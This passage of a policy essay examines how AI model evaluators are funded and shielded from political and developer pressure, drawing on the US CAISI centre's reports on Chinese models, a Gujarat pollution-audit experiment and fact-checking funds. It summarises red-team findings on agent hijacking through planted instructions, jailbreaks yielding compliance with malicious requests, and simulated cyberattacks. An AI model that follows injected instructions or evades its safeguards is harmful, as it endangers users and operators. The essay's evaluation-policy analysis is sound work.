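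The centre also gained tasks that are hard to reconcile with neutral testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. These duties give the centre a reason to want American models to do well in its tests.

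The second renaming looks more cosmetic. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that a September 2026 order made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

Trump's AI plan had also directed the centre to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. The centre's first such report, on the developer DeepSeek, appeared on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

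The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The largest gaps were in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model did about as well as DeepSeek's best while costing 35% less on average.

DeepSeek did worse on security. The centre planted malicious instructions in the material AI agents were working with, a technique called agent hijacking. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to obey them than agents built on leading American models. When the centre used a common jailbreaking method, which tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American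 models did.

Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation did not support such a broad claim, since it covered one Chinese company and no models from countries such as France or Canada.

Eric Hartford, a developer of open AI models, called the report a "hit piece". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he argues that the report was about control, not security, and that it contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft in the models. That is a fair reply to anyone who took "dangerous" to mean that DeepSeek was spying through its models, but it doesn't answer the hijacking results, because a model that follows a stranger's instructions is a risk even if its developer meant no harm.

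The choice of tests is easier to criticise. The centre measured how often models repeated the Chinese government's misleading claims, but the summary includes no similar test for the American government's. The cost finding relied on a single American model, yet NIST wrote in a heading that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models". The summary also gives a single jailbreaking figure for all the American models, although the most useful comparison for a business choosing a model to run on its own computers would have been with gpt-oss, the only one of them it could download.

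The centre's defenders can point out that it openly followed a presidential instruction and that companies needed the information. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote that the research helped businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" (Budd (2026)). DeepSeek's models are also free to download, so outsiders can repeat the tests that used public benchmarks, which they could not do with an unreleased American model. Even Hartford used the report's data to attack its framing. The measurements were probably sound, and politics mainly influenced which subjects the centre chose and how the department presented the results.

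### Later evaluations of Chinese models

The centre's later reports contain more that is favourable to the Chinese developers:

| Model and date of report | Unfavourable result | Favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI), December 2025 | Behind leading American models on cyber and software tasks; heavily censored in Chinese | Beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests; relatively uncensored in English |
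| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind the leading models | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai), July 2026 | Blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models | Probably the most capable model anyone could download when it came out |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), July 2026, with the British institute | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models | Completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts |

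The Kimi K2 results come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, and those for GLM-5.2 from NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). (The Kimi K3 results are about hacking ability, so "favourable" here means capable, not safe.)

The second DeepSeek evaluation was better than the first. The centre fixed its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also explained that it used GPT-5.4 mini for the cost comparison because no other American model was close enough in both ability and price. DeepSeek's own figures had put V4 level with American models about two months old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the lag at eight months, partly because it used private tests that DeepSeek had not reported. Government evaluators can therefore correct a developer's flattering account of its product. The finding on cost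 was unwelcome to the American government, which had advertised the opposite result seven months earlier.

The Kimi K3 report was less transparent. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of writing software exploits, and Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, noted that the American models averaged 76.2%. Like METR's Frontier Risk Report, the assessment also avoided comparing American developers with each other. The British institute named OpenAI's models in its own reports later that year, so it had no general rule against naming models.

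Since the centre was renamed in 2025, every evaluation of a particular model on its public list has been of a Chinese model. American models appear mostly for comparison. The centre does look for flaws in American models too. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that the centre had found a way for an attacker to take over ChatGPT Agent sessions, and said it had fixed the problem within one business day. Waiting for a fix before publishing is normal in computer security, but readers learned of this flaw from the developer and of DeepSeek's flaws from a press release quoting the commerce secretary.

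### Who decides what the American centre publishes

On 9 June 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. The pause was to last while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order calls for developers to voluntarily share certain models with the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. It also sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers.

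The pause seems to have been incomplete. The centre published the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments in July, and NIST's list also includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, a model released in August. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre still issues guidance, including a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, which is open for comment until February 2027.

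Officials had a plausible security reason for not publishing some results, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help criminals. But the British institute publishes similar findings, and the reports that did appear after the order were about Chinese models. This does not prove that officials suppressed unfavourable results about American companies, but it would make a reasonable reader suspicious, even if every decision had a good explanation.

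The White House has also become more involved in running the centre. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Lutnick had already invited the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. The next month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that centre officials had been told to report informally to a White House office.

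The administration also did not publish its voluntary testing framework after finishing it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A nonprofit, Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermines trust in its oversight of AI. Publishing the framework would be one of the easier ways to respond to that criticism.

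According to Curi, some White House officials distrust private evaluators because of their close ties to AI companies. This worry is reasonable, and a well-funded government evaluator that published its own findings would be a good response.

### Protection from ministers and changes of policy

Neither government's evaluator has much protection from political control. The British institute cites long-term funding commitments and the prime minister's support, but a later government could withdraw both. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised to make it an arm's-length body, which would have given its managers some independence from ministers. Two years later it still describes itself as part of the technology department. It seems to have no equivalent of the 1957 law that protects Agence France-Presse from political control.

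The American centre has some support in Congress, which sets its budget. In a letter, Budd asked the White House to let the centre keep working and, where possible, publish. But Budd defended the centre partly by praising its exposure of weaknesses in Chinese models. If such reports win the centre allies, it has an awkward incentive to keep producing them. Money from Congress also doesn't guarantee that the public will see any results.

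A law could provide stronger protection by giving the head of each body a fixed term, entitling the evaluators to test models before release, and requiring them to publish their findings or state publicly that they were withholding them. Ministers could still influence the budget, but they would find it harder to suppress a report unnoticed. At present a government evaluator may be less free to complain than a private one. If a developer shuts METR out, METR can tell the public, but civil servants ordered not to publish usually have to obey.

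## Pooled funds and assigned auditors: evidence and proposals

In a pooled fund, several payers contribute money, and a separate body chooses the assessors and pays them from the fund. Anthropic has said it would prefer such a fund, or government money, to paying its evaluators directly. The best evidence that this kind of change can work comes from pollution audits in India.

### The experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat

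Since 1996 the industrial state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant ordinarily chooses and pays its own auditor. The rules looked strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

In practice, hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 at the textile plants that made up most of the market, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

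Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half carried on as before. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
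- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the repeat readings matched their own. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The bonus tied auditors' pay to whether someone else could reproduce their readings, regardless of whether those readings favored the plant.

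Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The misreporting was especially bad for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, where auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit and repeat visits found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that some were invented.

In the treatment group, false reports of compliance were about 80% less common. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time were also less likely to report compliance at the treatment plants, so the improvement can't have come simply from recruiting more honest auditors. Suspiciously many soot readings in the treatment group still fell just below the limit, which shows that some false reporting continued.

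About six months after the last audits, the treatment plants' emissions were also on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. This estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it. The reduction came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

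Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. It was much more lenient with smaller violations. Honest audits reduced pollution because the regulator could act on them, and plants knew it. An accurate report on an AI model may achieve less if nobody has the power to act on it.

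The regulator was convinced enough to change its rules. In 2015 it began requiring random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. (J-PAL is the research network to which the experiment's authors belong.)

### Why the experiment does not isolate pooled payment

The researchers in Gujarat introduced the first three changes together and had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore shows that the package worked, but not how much the central pool contributed, so people who want a pooled fund for AI could easily claim too much from it.

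Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the treatment depended on each other. If a pool had paid the auditors but plants had still chosen them, plants could have kept shopping for a lenient one. If the researchers had assigned auditors but nobody had repeated their readings, a plant could have paid its auditor on the side. Only the bonus has any separate evidence. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped when the bonus began, but the researchers did not randomise that change, so something else may have caused the jump.

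The pool also differed from those proposed for AI because the researchers raised the money themselves. The polluters did not finance it, so they could not threaten to stop paying. The experiment therefore did not test whether a pool works when the companies being assessed supply the money.

Credit ratings offer some evidence on the effect of payment alone. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison by Strobl and Xia of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This suggests that the source of payment matters by itself, although the comparison was not an experiment and the agencies may have differed in other ways.

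Pollution is also easier to recheck than most of what AI evaluators study. Two people can measure the same chimney ten days apart and compare numbers. A second evaluator could repeat a fixed set of test questions even more exactly, if the developer kept the same version of the model available. But two careful evaluators could read the same evidence about a developer's monitoring and disagree on whether it was adequate. A bonus for matching the second opinion would then reward evaluators for giving the conventional judgment, whether or not it was accurate.

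### Two pooled funds for fact-checkers

Fact-checkers have several years of experience with pooled funds. The two below are large for the field. Google paid to launch the European one and funded at least the first rounds of the other.

| | Global Fact Check Fund | European Media and Information Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 2023 | March 2021 |
| Google's contribution | $13.2 million, with YouTube | €25 million over five years |
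| Who runs it | The IFCN's staff, with a steering committee | The Calouste Gulbenkian Foundation and the European University Institute |
| Who chooses recipients | A selection committee of media professionals | A management committee, after outside experts score the applications |
| Size of grants | $25,000, $50,000 or $100,000 in the original programme | About €70,000 on average for fact-checking projects approved in 2024 |

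The European fund has the stricter rules. According to the European Media and Information Fund's *Annual Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025), donors can't sit on its committees, appoint their members, set research priorities or influence which projects win. The experts who score applications declare their interests. The European University Institute can't apply for grants, although it received €1.3 million in the fund's 2024–25 financial year for its work on the fund, including scholarships and conferences. Keeping the fund independent of its donor costs money. The two host institutions and the management committee together accounted for about 22% of that year's spending.

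The Global Fact Check Fund also separates Google from the choice of recipients, but it doesn't keep the recipients as far from the fund. In spring 2025, the International Fact-Checking Network's *Global Fact Check Fund* page listed a steering committee that included staff of KRIK in Serbia and Aos Fatos in Brazil. Poynter reported that both organisations later won grants of $30,000 in a round that funded 25 of 51 eligible applicants. A different committee chose the winners and about half the applicants succeeded, so this isn't evidence of favouritism. But in a small field, the people who know enough to guide a fund often work for organisations that need its money, and AI evaluation would have the same problem.

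Google gave the IFCN the grant even though the network had earlier called YouTube one of the "major conduits" of disinformation. Fox News pointed this out in its report on the new fund, and also described the Poynter Institute as left-leaning. A separate fund can address the suspicion that Google was buying verdicts, but not the suspicion that the people distributing the money have political views of their own.

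The first round of the Global Fact Check Fund distributed $875,000 of pooled money in grants of $25,000 each, and the winners included a group in Kazakhstan that planned to check propaganda about the war in Ukraine, according to Poynter (2023). Such a group might have struggled to win a contract from Google directly. Recipients could spend these grants on salaries and other ordinary running costs, which left them fairly free to choose their subjects. The fund awarded larger grants in separate rounds for new initiatives or specific projects.

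### What happened when Google's money ran out

The *2021-2022 EMIF Assessment Report* (2022) explains that the founders of the European Media and Information Fund intended it to have many donors. Four years after its launch, the fund's accounts still showed contributions of exactly €25 million, the sum Google had promised. It had drawn up a fundraising strategy, printed brochures and approached numerous organisations, apparently without finding a second donor.

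The fund planned €5.9 million in new grants for 2024–25 and only €217,500 for the following year. Google's commitment had always been for five years, and the money had run out. One of the fund's last calls, which closed in February 2026, offered a total of €150,000 to help fact-checkers and others facing threats, according to GFMD's *European Media and Information Fund (EMIF) SAFE Initiative*.

Full Fact, a British charity, lost its Google money more abruptly. In 2024, over £1 million of its £2.9 million income came from Google. Tobitt reported that part of this came directly and part through funds that Google supported, including £443,482 for AI tools through a foundation called Tides. In October 2025, Full Fact (2025) announced that all of this support had ended or would not continue. It suspected that Google wanted to please the American administration, but offered no direct evidence.

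Sending the money through an intermediary therefore gave Full Fact little protection. The charity survived by cutting costs and finding new donors, including more than 2,000 people who give monthly. Its income in 2025 was slightly higher than the year before, but that income may include money Google paid before it stopped funding the charity.

The Global Fact Check Fund has continued on a smaller scale. Its original three-year programme was due to end in 2025. It has since made two rounds of 25 grants, each worth $30,000, to help fact-checkers stay in business. One went to Factchequeado (2026), which serves Spanish speakers in the United States and will use the grant to recruit individual donors. Poynter did not say who funded the first round when it announced it, so it is unclear whether Google still contributes.

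Public money has filled a small part of the gap. EFCSN, the European fact-checkers' network, is distributing nearly €730,000 from the European Union among 23 projects. That averages about €32,000 per project, too little to replace a contract like those Meta gave its partners.

Both of the larger funds relied heavily on one company, Google, so they did not spread the risk as a true pool would. Although they could stop Google from punishing a fact-checker for a particular verdict (nothing suggests that it tried), they could not make Google or anyone else keep paying for fact-checking.

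### The proposed AI Assessment Fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, July 2025) proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. It compares the fund with TÜV, the German system of independent safety inspection, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs set up an inspection association after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865.

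Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When Koivula and Tlaie wrote, the leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid about $10 million to $50 million a year. They say this is similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

Spending has since grown, so the same percentage would raise far more. The biggest technology companies plan to spend around $200 billion each in 2026, and 0.05% of that is $100 million, half of what Anthropic expects to invest each year in its evaluation agreement with Accenture. The industry can afford the contribution. Developers would find it harder to give up choosing their assessor than to pay.

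The real yield would be smaller, because not all of this spending is on AI. Amazon builds warehouses as well as data centres, and many data centres run ordinary business software. If AI accounted for 60% of a $200 billion budget, the contribution would be $60 million. Companies would have a reason to classify as little of their spending as possible as AI, so someone independent would have to check the figures.

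Capital spending also misses part of the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so the cost of the buildings and chips appears in another company's accounts. Under a formula based on capital spending, Amazon could pay more towards testing Anthropic's models than Anthropic does. A formula based on what each developer spends on computing, whether it owns or rents the machines, would be fairer.

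The proposal has several sensible details. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to meet a minimum standard, and those working with a single company would rotate after a set period. Assessors could report attempted interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula and Tlaie don't specify the sanctions. This is a serious gap because the harshest sanction available to a voluntary fund may be to expel a company that already wants to leave.

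### The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund

The AI industry already has a smaller pool. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund began in 2023 with just over $10 million from developers and philanthropists. Koivula and Tlaie suggest expanding it to provide the initial funding for their proposal, and they approve of the early decision to have an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, run it.

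The AI Safety Fund mostly supports research, such as work on better testing methods. This is useful, but competitors can finance it together much more easily than evaluations of their own models. A grant to invent a test doesn't produce a verdict on OpenAI's next model, so OpenAI has little reason to object to whoever receives it. The fund shows that developers will pool some money, but it doesn't show that they will let the pool send an assessor into their offices.

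The Forum would also be poorly suited to host an assessment fund permanently, because it is the developers' own industry body. It could reasonably help start one, provided it gave up control before the first assessment.

### Three weaknesses of a voluntary pool

If six developers each pay $50 million a year into a fund and one withdraws after a harsh report, the fund loses a sixth of its income. This is better than a direct contract, under which the assessor might lose all its income from that developer. But the loss falls on every assessor the fund supports, and they may quietly blame the colleague who wrote the report and press the fund's managers to avoid another harsh one.

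Long funding commitments would help. Google's five-year commitment let the European fund make 113 grants without needing a renewal. An AI fund could ask for five years' contributions in advance, or require two years' notice before a company left. Neither arrangement would stop many companies from leaving at once if the industry turned against outside testing, as several large funders turned away from fact-checking within about a year, starting with Meta.

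Developers may also control the fund's board, formally or informally. Directors could then steer money away from subjects awkward for developers without interfering with any verdict. The European fund's ban on donors setting priorities or appointing committee members is a good model. An AI version should also cover people who recently worked for a donor or own its shares, since such people are common in AI.

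Access is the most difficult problem, because the developer still owns the model even when a pool pays the assessor. Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors must have enough access, and suggest encrypted analysis and secure testing environments. These make it safer for a developer to give access but don't oblige it to do so.

A fund could oblige developers to admit its assessors by making access a condition of membership. Otherwise, a developer could turn away the assessor the fund chose. Every contributor would promise in advance to admit any qualified assessor the fund sent, on standard terms, and the fund would announce any refusal. Developers would probably insist on screening assessors for security, as OpenAI does with Transluce's staff. The fund should then let them object to a particular person only for stated reasons, and decide for itself whether the objection was fair.

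### Compulsory levies and assigned assessors

A law could deal with these problems more directly. A compulsory levy would stop developers from withdrawing their money, and a regulator that assigned assessors would stop them from shopping for a lenient one. A legal right to inspect unreleased models and internal records would solve much of the access problem. American bank supervision already combines all three measures. A country could adopt any one of them alone, but the Gujarat results suggest that they would work better together.

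Brundage and colleagues discuss both industry-wide levies and funds run by a regulator. They note that even a small levy could greatly expand AI auditing. They recommend no particular payment model because there is little evidence about how the alternatives perform. They also consider payment by insurers, who have a strong interest in measuring risk accurately. This arrangement seems promising for ordinary losses, such as when a faulty AI agent deletes a customer's records. An insurer has less reason to pay for accurate estimates of a catastrophe that its policy excludes, or of harm for which nobody can sue.

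Existing rules mostly make assessment compulsory without changing who pays for it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to undergo independent external evaluation, at least where they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary but makes it easier to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Meta had not signed by January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues.

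The Illinois law of July 2026 goes further in that it will require audits of large developers. But it does not seem to provide for a levy or assigned auditors, so it may resemble Gujarat's old system. Illinois could improve on that by letting a public body draw the auditor from an approved list, with the developer still paying a fixed fee.

Mandatory audits have limits too. Gujarat could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, yet about 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted none in a given year, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them. AI developers have better lawyers than small textile factories do, and could argue at length over which models a similar rule covered.

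A regulator may also be biased. If the officials who oversee the American government's testing centre also assigned private assessors, they could send the most lenient ones to a favoured company. A random draw from a published list would make this harder. A law that kept the levy out of the ordinary government budget would make it harder for a minister to divert or cut the money.

Random assignment needs enough qualified assessors to choose from. Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part in each year of the Gujarat experiment. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model for scheming, and a specialist in viruses would not be qualified to do it. Assessors would have to be drawn at random within each speciality, which might have only two or three qualified organisations. Assessors also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than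 a year where such learning is costly, which would suit AI.

Someone would also have to repeat a sample of the assessors' work. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees financial auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. This body could rerun a fifth of each assessor's tests, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings. Assessors would then have a reason to be accurate even when nobody outside the developer could see their evidence.

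Developers could start a trial without waiting for legislation. They could agree on 40 narrow evaluations over a year, such as tests of whether a model's safeguards can be broken. For each one, a coin toss would decide whether the developer or a fund chose the assessor, and a second toss would decide which of them paid. A separate team would then repeat all 40 without knowing the result of either toss. A trial this small could detect only a large effect, but it would separate the effect of who chooses the assessor from the effect of who pays, which the Gujarat experiment could not do.
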